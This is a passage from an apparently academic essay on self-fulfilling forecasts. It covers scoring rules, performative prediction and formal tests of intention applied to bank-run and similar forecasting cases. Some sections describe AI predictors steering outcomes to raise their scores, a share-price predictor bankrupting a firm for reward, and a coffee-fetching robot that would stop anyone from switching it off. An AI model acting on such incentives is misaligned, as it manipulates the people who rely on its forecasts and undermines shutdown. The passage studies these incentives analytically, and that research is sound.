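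Theorists reach the usual verdict by ignoring your credence's influence on the outcome. They calculate how accurate each credence would be if you succeeded and if you failed, then weight the results by how likely you currently think success is. If you currently think it is 50% likely, and error is squared, a credence of 1 has an expected error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a credence of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25. But you know that if you adopted a credence of 1, you would succeed and your error would be zero. Carr concludes that the calculation does not measure how accurate you should expect your own beliefs to be.

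Carr doesn't recommend making yourself certain. You might have good evidence, such as a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in these situations. It would also be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. She agrees that belief should match the world and not mould it, but argues that the aim of accuracy doesn't explain why. Theorists can either adopt rules that really do pursue accuracy, which will sometimes recommend manipulation, or keep the rules that ignore influence and justify them another way. She prefers to keep the rules, but thinks nobody has yet justified them. In a later paper, Carr (2019) argues that accuracy-based defences of several standard rules of belief succeed only if the theory ignores consequences in this way.

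Separating acts from states doesn't solve the problem in the handstand case, according to Carr. In Imps, one can approve of the act and criticise the state it leads to. But there is nothing wrong with being certain that you will do a handstand if you will do it. The only possible complaint is about how you became certain, and the pursuit of accuracy recommends becoming certain in that way.

Konek and Levinstein answer Carr with an analogy about birthday presents. Suppose you want the present you give your partner to match what she wants. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want them, or you could pay attention to what she already wants. The pill will probably produce a better match, but only paying attention produces a match in the right way. Similarly, they say, good rules of belief are a means to being accurate in the right way, by fitting beliefs to the world.

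That seems a fair description of what people admire in a good forecaster. But the value of a match doesn't explain why one way of achieving it is the right one. Someone who cared only about the match would have no reason not to take the pill, and a forecaster who wants *only* to be right is in the same position. The analogy shows that there is a better aim than hers, but not that her aim excludes acting to make her forecasts accurate.

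Roth objects instead that the same kind of bribe can arise for desires. In his example, one of several boxes visibly contains a pile of mud. If you desire the mud, he will put all the good presents in the even-numbered boxes, so that you can then desire the right ones. Direction of fit gives Konek and Levinstein a reason to refuse Emily's bribe but, Roth argues, forces them to accept this one, and he thinks accepting it is just as bad. He proposes that causing *other* good beliefs never makes a belief better, and causing other good desires never makes a desire better. This rule would stop Emily from denying that she can see a child, but it would let Bob believe either that he will make the jump or that he won't, because each belief makes itself true. A predictor that followed the rule would refuse Emily's bribe but might still cause the bank to fail by predicting that it will.

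### Publishing is an act

The children react to Emily's thoughts, and Bob's confidence affects his own jump. Depositors can't read a forecaster's mind, so they react only to what she publishes. King and Mertens count announcing a prediction, including deciding how and to whom to announce it, as a way of using it. The forecaster's belief and her publication therefore need separate assessments.

Her belief may be beyond criticism. Once she has decided to publish "it will fail", she has excellent evidence that the bank will fail, and she can believe it on that evidence, just as an honest detective writes down what she sees. But publishing is an act, and Konek and Levinstein judge acts by what they cause. They note that one could judge building a particle collider, reading your sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal by how much accuracy it would produce. They call this a practical evaluation,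 even when accuracy is the goal. Publishing a forecast can be evaluated in the same way. For someone who cares only about accuracy, publishing is a good act if the forecast turns out right, and this one turns out right because of the withdrawals.

Forecasters can keep their publications as innocent as their beliefs by publishing only what they already believe, but this works only when the belief comes first. The astronomer's belief about the comet does come first, and it settles what to publish. What the bank forecaster ought to believe about the bank, however, depends on what she is going to publish. Until she decides, she can know only that the bank will fail if she predicts failure and survive if she predicts survival. Both of those beliefs fit the world, but neither tells her which answer to give.

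The gap between belief and publication is even wider if Emily enters a forecasting tournament. Suppose the tournament scores eleven published answers by squared error, and the children react to her published answer about the child in front of her, not her belief. She can then lower her expected penalty from 2.5 to 1 by publishing that there is no child in front of her while correctly believing that there is one. Her beliefs still fit the world. The tournament scores only accuracy, so the objection that she is lying would concern her honesty and not her score.

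Emily's published answer is also a clearer case than the bank forecast of using people's reactions as a means. "The bank will fail" turns out to be correct, so someone could try to explain why the forecaster gave it without mentioning the withdrawals. No one could explain "there is no child in front of me" that way, because it is wrong and adds a full point to her penalty. Its only benefit is that it brings out the other ten children. A predictor that knowingly gets one question wrong in order to be right about ten others is relying on the effects of its answer.

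### Free to believe either answer

The philosopher David Velleman uses the term "epistemic freedom" for the position of someone who will be right whichever way they go, and he thinks people have this freedom about their own actions. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* quote his distinction between two ways the future may be open. It is metaphysically open if the present and the laws of nature don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how a person must describe the future to describe it correctly.

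He can say this because he takes an intention to be a kind of self-fulfilling belief. If you intend to stay up reading, you believe that you will do so as a result of this very belief. You could have believed instead that you would go to bed, and you would have been right. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) discusses several related accounts, using the example of Tamsin, who is deciding between bed and her book. On these accounts, she feels free because none of her beliefs compels her to decide one way.

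Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that Velleman's view conflates acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. Suppose someone will give you a million dollars if you believe you will be a millionaire, and you have no other prospect of becoming one. You know that your belief will be true whether you believe you will be a millionaire or believe you won't, but you don't yet know which is true. Antill argues that if belief aims at what is true, the money can't be your reason for believing, and that you would be neither able nor permitted to believe on that basis. He notes that Velleman, in later work with Nishi Shah, describes the aim of belief as believing something only if it is so.

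Antill's distinction is probably the best version of the claim that aiming at accuracy excludes making one's own answer come true. In the bank case, someone who wants to publish whatever is true has no way to choose an answer, while someone who wants to publish something that will be true has two good options. A reward for accuracy encourages the second aim because it is given for any match between the answer and the outcome, however the match came about. People can also publish an answer at will, even if they can't believe it at will.

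It is less clear how the forecaster chooses between two answers that would both be right. Wanting to be accurate gives her a reason to choose one of them, but no reason to prefer either. She might predict survival out of kindness to the depositors, or failure because it will sell more newspapers, but then she wants something besides being right. If she wants only to be right, she may have to choose at random.

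She may still be using the run as a means, even though accuracy never favoured a run over calm. Suppose two equally good roads lead to the next town, and a traveller tosses a coin and takes the one on the left. The coin explains why she took that road rather than the other, but the road is still her means of getting to the town. Philosophers call such ties Buridan cases, after the donkey that supposedly starved between two identical bales of hay. Antill doubts that practical reasons can break a tie between beliefs, but a tie between publications is easier to break because a person can simply choose what to publish.

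*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper, contrasts the question of whether you will lose with the question of whether *to* lose. You can answer the first from evidence, for example that your opponent is much better than you. If you answer the second by deciding to lose, you have formed an intention to lose. The bank forecaster's question looks like the first kind, but her evidence can't answer it until she has decided whether to publish "it will fail", and that decision gives her an intention. Strictly, she intends only to publish, since the withdrawals are other people's actions. But she chose to publish that answer because it would be right, and she is counting on the withdrawals to make it right.

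### Whether it is still a prediction

King and Mertens think that the people involved in a typical self-fulfilling prediction don't intend its outcome, partly because of what predictions are for. The goal of predicting is to identify what is likely to happen, not to steer events, and the goal of using a prediction is to treat an uncertain outcome as given and get on with something else. Both goals conflict with intending to bring the outcome about.

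This is plausible as an account of the practice, but people who take part in a practice don't always share its goal. An exam is meant to find out what students know, but a student who wants only the mark may be happy to steal the paper. A forecaster who wants only to be right could likewise be happy to bring about what they predicted. King and Mertens's claim is only about what is typical, and they allow for exceptions, such as the police captain who orders extra patrols so that a prediction will come true.

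They also doubt that a statement is still a prediction when everyone treats it only as a means to the outcome, because it is no longer an attempt to reflect an independent reality. This applies to a speculator who has bet against the bank, if everyone knows she is trying to start a run. Any other act that started the same run, such as throwing a brick through the bank's window, would serve her purpose as well as her announcement does.

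It fits much less well when a forecaster wants the outcome for the sake of accuracy. A brick or a starting pistol is no use to her, because neither can be right or wrong. She needs the run to make her statement correct, so the statement isn't only a way to start one. King and Mertens would still be correct that she isn't trying to reflect an independent reality.

Even depositors who know exactly what she is doing have a reason to withdraw if they expect the others to, so no one has to be confused, either. Something similar happens when a person tells a friend "I'll be there at eight". Both know it will be true only because the speaker makes it true, but the friend can rely on it, and the speaker can turn out to be wrong.

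King and Mertens could call this a statement of intention and not a prediction, although Velleman thinks an intention is itself a belief about what will happen. If they reserve the word "prediction" for attempts to reflect an independent reality, then the bank forecaster has stopped making predictions, but a tournament would still give her full marks for the answer.

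## What a score for accuracy rewards when answers change outcomes

The bank forecaster has so far had to answer yes or no, and a tournament would give her full marks for either answer. Many tournaments ask for a probability instead, which makes it possible to calculate how much a forecaster gains by describing the outcome correctly and how much by changing it.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule awards points that depend on the announced probability and on what happens. Under a *proper* scoring rule, honest reports score best on average, as long as reports cannot affect outcomes. One example is the quadratic score. If a forecaster announces a probability p that there will be a run on the bank, the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use gives her:

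- 1 − 2(1 − p)² points if there is a run;
- 1 − 2p² points if there is no run.

So she starts with one point and loses twice her squared error, the same measure of error as in Emily's tournament. If she announces 90%, she gets 0.98 points if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't. If the run has a chance q of happening, her expected score is:

S(p, q) = 1 − 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

Suppose first that q doesn't depend on what she announces. Then the slope of her expected score as she raises p is 4(q − p). It rises while p is below q and falls once p is above q, so she does best by announcing q.

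A trusted forecast of a bank run does affect q. The *influence function* f gives the probability f(p) of a run after the forecaster announces probability p, so her expected score is S(p, f(p)). An announcement p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as honest forecasts because a reader can rely on them. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

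### Two ways to raise the score

If the forecaster raises p a little, she changes her answer and she also changes the chance of a run. Both changes affect her expected score, whose slope is now:

4(f(p) − p) + 2(2p − 1) × f′(p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the influence function, or how many percentage points the chance of a run rises for each point she adds to her forecast. Call the first term the matching part and the second the steering part. (Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general version for any number of outcomes and any smooth proper scoring rule.)

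The matching part is what a forecaster with no influence would face. It favours moving the answer towards whatever chance the run now has.

The steering part is her stake in the outcome multiplied by her influence over it. Her stake, 2(2p − 1), is her score if there is a run minus her score if there isn't. At 90% it is 1.6 points, which gives her the same kind of interest in the bank's failure as the speculator who bet against its shares. At 50% she has no stake, because she scores the same either way.

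At a fixed point the matching part is zero, but the steering part usually isn't. A forecaster who has announced exactly the right probability can therefore expect to score higher by announcing a slightly wrong one. If she exaggerates by a small amount, the gain from shifting the outcome is proportional to that amount, while the penalty for the mismatch depends on its square and is much smaller.

Chan found the same thing for every strictly proper scoring rule, in a model where the true chance moves towards the forecast. Chan also allowed for audits, with an expected fine that grows as the forecast gets further from the honest one. No fine makes the honest forecast the best one unless the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%, again because the expected fine for a very small lie is close to zero. Larger fines do bring the best forecast closer to the honest one.

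In the steering part, people's reactions work as a means. Suppose that 90% is a fixed point and the forecaster announces 95% instead. 95% is a worse description of the bank's prospects than 90%. Its only advantage is that it will lead more depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the outcome she has bet on more likely. Her belief about the withdrawals explains why she chose 95%, just as the terror bomber's belief that civilians will die explains why he flies his raid. The withdrawals have no such role in the matching part, which treats the chance of a run as given and rewards the answer for fitting it.

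### The bank run in numbers

For their version of the bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this influence function:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The paper gives only the function and its fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. The scores, slopes and sequences of forecasts below are new calculations from that function.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance once announced | Expected score |
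|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, so if the forecaster had to be honest, accuracy would give her no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail.

But she gets her highest score by announcing that a run is certain, even though its real chance will then be 94.6%. At 90%, the matching part of the slope is zero and the steering part is about 1.02, so going higher raises her score. The slope is still positive at 100%, so only the end of the scale stops her from exaggerating further. Starting from 10%, going lower raises her score, but only until about 3%, where the mismatch lowers it as fast as steering raises it.

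In the yes-or-no version of the case, a forecaster who wanted only to be right had to choose between failure and survival at random. Here she has a reason to make the bank fail, even though she doesn't care what happens to it. She can score up to 0.892 by exaggerating danger but only 0.844 by exaggerating calm, partly because depositors respond more strongly to a change in the forecast around 90% than around 10%.

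This didn't show in the yes-or-no version because its forecasts were completely self-fulfilling. Since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the two extreme answers were honest and also earned the highest possible score.

### Rewards for a predictable world

There is another way to see what the forecaster gains. In Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, the expected squared error splits into two amounts:

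expected squared error = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first is the mismatch between the forecast and the real chance. The second is how unpredictable the outcome is, which is greatest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The forecaster can change the second amount only if she can affect the outcome, as she can in the bank example. When she raises her forecast from 90% to 100%, the mismatch rises from 0 to 0.003, but the unpredictability falls from 0.090 to 0.051.

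A forecaster may therefore steer people towards outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not those outcomes are good for anyone. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which someone picks whichever of two options the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. One option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the person picks the better option and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better option a 20% chance and reports the other honestly, the person picks the worse option and the expected error falls to 0.1875. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody tries the better option.

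Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how people may react, an ordinary scoring rule can prevent this only if it gives the same score whatever happens. They propose scoring only the mismatch between the forecast and the real chance of the event. This is hard because nobody observes the real chance of a run. But if the same forecast covers several similar cases, the person running the tournament can compare it with how often the event happened, then subtract the part of the gap expected from luck. In principle, two cases are enough to make this estimate of the mismatch right on average.

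In the bank example, this would make 10%, 60% and 90% equally good and every other answer worse, so the forecaster would no longer be rewarded for certainty. She would still have some interest in how people react, because she can close a gap between her forecast and the real chance by changing either one. But she would have no reason to prefer a dishonest forecast to an honest one.

### How far the best answer strays

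If the best answer lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the matching and steering parts must cancel out there. For the quadratic score, this means that:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

The error in the best forecast equals the forecaster's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. Suppose the real chance moves by a fifth of any change in the forecast, and the honest forecast is 70%. With no fines, Chan's formula for this kind of influence gives a best forecast of about 76.7%, which produces a real chance of about 71.3%.

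When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can also score best by understating her confidence. In Chan's second model, which is about elections, a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win may lead that candidate's supporters to stay at home, which makes the result harder to predict.

The formula also suggests why honest forecasts are rarely optimal. For a fixed point to be the best answer, the steering part has to be zero there, so either the forecast must be exactly 50% or the influence function must be flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best answer for a randomly drawn smooth influence function is almost surely not a fixed point. The result excludes answers that give some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%, because the forecaster may want to give a more extreme answer there but be unable to. For every strictly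 proper rule, they also construct a case where the world dampens the forecaster's influence so much that there is only one fixed point, yet a dishonest answer still scores better.

The logarithmic score, which is the basis for training most language models, can reduce the problem. It gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. Under this score, the best answer in the bank example is about 97%, and the real chance is then about 94%. The gap is smaller than under the quadratic score because a forecaster who announces 100% risks an infinite penalty.

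Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how steep the influence function can be, some proper scoring rule brings the forecast with the best expected score as close as one likes to the real chance. The rule makes the penalty for a mismatch between the forecast and the real chance grow very quickly compared with the forecaster's stake in the outcome. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Boeken and colleagues, which concerns exact honesty and doesn't assume a limit on steepness.

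The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the prediction. If the slope of the influence function may be as high as 1 and the error must stay within one percentage point, an exponential rule like theirs penalizes a small error near 67% about 17 million times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to be accurate only where errors noticeably affect its score. They also prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect.

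With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can eliminate the error entirely. When the forecast's influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence. With only two outcomes, the chance of a run can only go up or down, but with three, a forecaster can misstate the probabilities in a direction that lowers her score only a little, while people's reactions push the outcome in another direction that raises it a lot.

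To see how large these errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts about five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear influence functions and the quadratic score. They abandoned 52 runs that took too long, leaving 948. The distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138.

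The size of the error correlated with the strength of the influence (about 0.31) and somewhat more strongly with how far the fixed point was from equal chances for all five outcomes (0.41). That fits the two-outcome formula, where influence does no harm to a forecast of 50%. The simulations used made-up worlds, so they provide little evidence about how much influence real forecasters have, but they suggest that large errors don't require unusual influence functions.

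### Stable and optimal answers

Research on performative prediction has names for the two kinds of answer in the bank example. An answer p is *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)), its score when its effect on the outcome is counted. An answer p* is *performatively stable* if no other p gives a higher S(p, f(p*)), where the outcome is held fixed at the one p* produces. For a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable answers are exactly the fixed points.

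In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are stable, and 100% is optimal. Someone who announced 100% and then saw that the real chance was 94.6% would wish she had announced 94.6%, if she treated that chance as fixed. But announcing 94.6% would have made the chance even lower.

A stable answer makes the matching part zero. This definition leaves out the steering part because it holds the outcome fixed, without counting how a different answer would have changed it.

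Stable and optimal answers also differ in what a predictor has to know to find them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can check whether an answer is stable by looking only at the outcomes it produced. Checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other answer, each judged on the outcomes it would have produced. A predictor can therefore arrive at a stable answer without knowing that anyone reacts to it, but it can't reliably find an optimal one without learning, in some form, how people would react to answers it didn't give.

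However, an answer can be stable regardless of why it was given. A forecaster might insist on announcing a fixed point, but pick the one with the highest expected score. She would never choose 60%, which scores only 0.52. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in general, a fixed point that lies between others is never the highest-scoring one. All of her options are honest, but she rejects 60% because it would leave depositors in a state that is hard to predict, so she is still using their reactions as a means to a higher score.

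A forecaster can avoid this by not comparing the fixed points. Suppose she sets each new forecast to the chance of a run that followed from her previous one, and depositors respond to each forecast in the same way as before. If she starts at 50%, her forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, reach 11.6% after ten updates, and approach 10%. If she starts at 70%, they rise to 88.0% after ten updates and approach 90%. Whether the bank is likely to fail depends on her first forecast, because she never considers which outcome would score better.

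Including the steering part can change where her forecasts end up. Suppose she starts at 55%, which makes the real chance 53.8%. If she keeps setting her forecast to the chance that the last one produced, her forecasts will drift down to 10% and calm the depositors. If she instead keeps making small changes that raise her expected score, the steering part outweighs the matching part, and her forecasts will climb to 100% and cause a run.

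The starting point can be a poor way to choose an outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) describes a group in which each person decides whether to give something up to help prevent a disaster, which may strike unless enough of them help. In the simplest version, they fully trust a forecast of what everyone will do, and each person helps only if the forecast implies that their help will make the difference. A forecast that nobody will help is then accurate, but so is one that names exactly as many helpers as the group needs. Góis and colleagues point out that maximising accuracy does not favour either forecast.

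Retraining on the last result can easily lead to the bad outcome. Suppose a group of ten needs five helpers. If the first forecast names exactly five people, they help and the forecast remains correct. If it names any other number, the forecasts soon settle on nobody helping. For instance, a forecast that all ten will help convinces each of them that the others can manage. A first forecast made by tossing a coin for each person would name exactly five people only about a quarter of the time. Góis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and show that a predictor can achieve more cooperation by giving up some accuracy. Such a predictor would be steering people deliberately, but for their benefit rather than for a better accuracy score.

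### Which learning methods reach stable answers

The simple updating rule resembles how people train many machine learning systems. Suppose a system announces a probability, observes whether there was a run, and adjusts itself so that it would have scored slightly better *on that outcome*. The adjustment does not account for the possibility that another answer would have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, on average, such a system follows only the matching part of the slope, so it settles at fixed points rather than at performatively optimal answers.

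Other training methods reward a system for steering the outcome. If a system tries out various answers and gives more weight to those that scored well, it will learn to prefer answers whose effects raise the score, even if nobody designed it to have any influence. Selection can have the same effect. If an engineer trains several systems in the first way and keeps the one with the highest total score, this favours any system that has found some way to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that a system trained with the right incentives may still pursue some other objective in new cases.

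Even methods that ignore the steering part don't always reach a stable answer. In the original work on performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if a number called ρ ("rho") is below 1. This number measures how strongly a model influences the data, relative to how sharply the loss penalises errors. For a single probability scored by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the influence function. In the bank example it is about 1.245, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the forecaster can end up at different answers.

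A fixed point is still easy to find for a single probability, but it can be hard to find for a model with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method, and the hardest of them include finding equilibria in games. The difficulty remains even when the loss is quadratic and the model's influence on the data is linear. The paper also proves that any algorithm that repeatedly refits the model to the data it produces may need exponentially many refits.

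Sometimes no answer is stable. Suppose a disease will spread unless the government vaccinates everyone, which it will do only if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast of 0% is followed by an outbreak, so a forecaster who retrains on that result announces 100%. Then there is no outbreak, and she goes back to 0%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a case with this structure, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

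Their solution is to let the predictor choose at random among several answers. Such a mixture is stable if no single answer would have done better on the outcomes the mixture produced. Alternating between 0% and 100% is not stable, because both forecasts are always wrong and a constant 50% would have had only a quarter of the squared error on the same outcomes. A mixture in which the forecaster announces 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half is nearly stable. Half of her forecasts are followed by outbreaks, and a constant 50% would have reduced her average squared error by only about 0.0005.

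Farina and Perdomo prove that every *no-regret* learning method produces a stable mixture, however people react to its predictions. A method has no regret if its average loss over time is hardly any worse than that of the best single answer it could have given. The comparison uses the outcomes that actually occurred, not those the other answer would have caused, so it omits the steering part, just as the definition of a stable answer does. Many familiar methods have no regret, including common forms of gradient descent, in which a system repeatedly makes small changes that reduce its loss.

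But the predictor may have to release many models to find the mixture. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give an algorithm that needs far fewer releases. Reducing the permitted error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number of releases, whereas under the no-regret approach it would increase the number about a hundredfold even in favourable cases. They also prove that no method can do much better in general when high precision matters.

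They also show that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in the kind of mixture this algorithm finds gives a single stable model. The bank example illustrates why this requires weak influence. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between announcing 10% and 90% has a stable mixture, because each forecast is correct when she makes it. But if she announced their average, 50%, the real chance of a run would be 47.6%.

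## Testing for intention by holding the outcome fixed

A stable answer is one that would still score best if its outcome were going to happen anyway. Researchers have used a similar thought experiment to define intention, for machines as well as people. They suppose that some effect of an action was going to happen whatever the agent did, and ask whether an alternative would then have been just as good. (The Counterfactual Test, which Kamm rejected, does the reverse and imagines that the effect would not happen.)

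### A garage fire

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were the same outcome guaranteed.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurers were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

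People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough on its own. A donor might give to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, but keep her money if giving would achieve only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore count a group of outcomes as intended together if guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. The second condition excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

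Their definition builds on one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The older definition uses much the same guarantee to identify the variables an agent is trying to affect. Under that definition, the agent intends the best value each of those variables might take, so a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends the patient to live, even if the patient dies.

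Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be one the agent can't bring about. They imagine a recommender system that shows a user addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the system, but the system can't cause this. On the older definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes its own decision causes it, so an astronomer can't intend a comet's return, even if they would gain from it.

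### The path from answer to reward

These definitions are easier to apply with a causal influence diagram, which represents a decision as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's choices, circles for other things that may happen, and diamonds for what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when choosing, and any other arrow shows that one thing affects another. In Bob's diagram, arrows run from the fire to the insurance payment and from the payment to his reward. Another arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no arrow leads out of the car.

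Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. Bob's insurance payment lies on such a path, but Alice's car doesn't.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded after people have traded on the prediction. An arrow runs from the prediction to the state of the world, and the reward depends on whether the two match. If people trust the system enough, it can predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, bankrupt the company by doing so, and receive the full reward. The diagram for ordinary supervised learning has no such arrow, because the correct answers don't depend on the system's output. A system trained that way keeps acting as if the arrow were missing,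 even if people later start to act on its answers. Testing what a predictor intends therefore requires a diagram of the world as the predictor represents it, which may differ from the actual world.

In the bank forecaster's diagram, one path runs from her answer through the withdrawals and the bank's failure to her reward. A second path runs directly from her answer to her reward, because the score compares the answer with the outcome. The bank's failure is on a path to her reward, but the savers' losses are not.

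The failure can be on such a path without her intending it. Ward and colleagues show only that every diagram with such a path fits *some* situation in which the agent intends the outcome. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already proved in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that the same condition determines where an "instrumental control incentive" is possible. An agent has this incentive if its choice would affect its reward through its influence on one particular variable, leaving aside the choice's other effects. Suppose the forecaster's scored answer is still "it will fail", but depositors react as they would have to "it will survive". The bank survives and her answer is wrong, so her influence on the bank affects her score and she has the incentive. But the incentive is a feature of her situation, and another forecaster in the same position might have it and still choose an answer for some other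 reason.

### A bank that was going to fail anyway

Suppose the forecaster gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. She predicts that a sound bank will fail, depositors panic and withdraw their money, the bank fails, and she gets her point. To apply the simple test, suppose the bank would have failed whatever she said. "It will survive" would then have been wrong and earned nothing, so guaranteeing the failure makes that alternative worse. By this test, she doesn't intend the failure. She doesn't intend the withdrawals either, because guaranteeing them would also make "it will survive" wrong.

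This is a strange result, given that she gets her point only because the bank fails. It also seems to conflict with the legal view of means. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American criminal law, and requires that anyone who directly intends a result also intends whatever they must bring about first in order to get it. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The insurers will pay only if the plane is destroyed, so the bomber intends the explosion. The passengers' deaths do nothing to bring in the money, but they are virtually certain if the bomb goes off, and lawyers call this "oblique" intent. (It can be enough for murder.)

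By Ashton's requirement, the forecaster intends the failure, because her answer causes the failure and "it will fail" can't be right unless the failure happens. Kamm's corkscrew case seems to be an exception to the requirement, but the exception doesn't cover a forecaster who gave her answer only to be right.

Another of Ashton's clauses is too broad, because it would count almost every foreseen side effect as directly intended. Under this clause, an agent directly intends a result if they could foresee that some other available action was less likely to cause it. The bomber could have stayed at home, so the clause implies that he directly intends the passengers' deaths. It also implies that the forecaster directly intends the savers' losses. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do when they can't directly observe what a defendant was thinking.

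Ward and colleagues designed their definition to meet Ashton's requirement about means, and it does so in their example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so under the definition it intends them all. The forecaster's answer both frightens the depositors and is what the scorer compares with the outcome. If the bank is going to fail anyway, she no longer needs to frighten anyone, but she can't skip her answer because she still needs to have said "it will fail" when the scorer checks it.

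### One answer, two copies

Another problem with the comparison is that "it will survive" would also have earned a point. Under the refined definition, the forecaster intends the smallest group of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Here the alternative is just as good without any guarantee. So if "it will survive" is the only alternative, the definition implies that she doesn't intend anything by her answer, not even to be right.

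In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, but if the alternative is having no job, he also intends to earn the money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies the definition choose the alternatives, and suggest that doing nothing is often a natural choice.

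For the forecaster, doing nothing means giving no answer and earning no points. It also helps to treat the copy of her answer that depositors read separately from the copy in the scorer's file. The table shows what she would earn by staying silent if various effects of her answer were going to happen anyway.

| What happens even though she says nothing | Points |
|---|---|
| Nothing that her answer would have caused | 0 |
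| The bank fails | 0, because she has no answer on file |
| The scorer's file contains "it will fail" | 0, because the bank survives |
| Both | 1 |

Silence would be as good for her as speaking only if the entry still went into the file and the bank still failed. Neither outcome is enough alone, so they form a smallest group, and by the refined definition she intends both. If she had predicted survival, the entry alone would have been enough, because depositors who heard nothing would have left their money in the bank. With the case set up this way, she would not intend the bank's survival unless it would have failed without her prediction.

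The result therefore depends on how many variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in Thomson's Loop case. If the model has one variable for whether the trolley hits the man and another for whether he dies, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the bystander intends his death. They think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the closeness problem again, except that whoever builds the model now has to decide whether to use one variable or two.

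Drawing two copies of the forecaster's answer seems right, because depositors and the scorer use them differently. A depositor might misread the newspaper while the scorer's file is correct, or the other way round. Under the simple test, she gets the benefit of the doubt only because the test treats her answer as a single thing.

### Exaggerating to get a higher score

The simple test works much better on a forecaster who announces probabilities. In the earlier example, she scored best by announcing that a run was certain, which made its real chance 94.6%. If the chance had been 94.6% whatever she announced, her best report would have been 94.6%.

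| Announcement | Expected score if depositors react to it | Expected score if the chance is 94.6% anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.892 | 0.892 |
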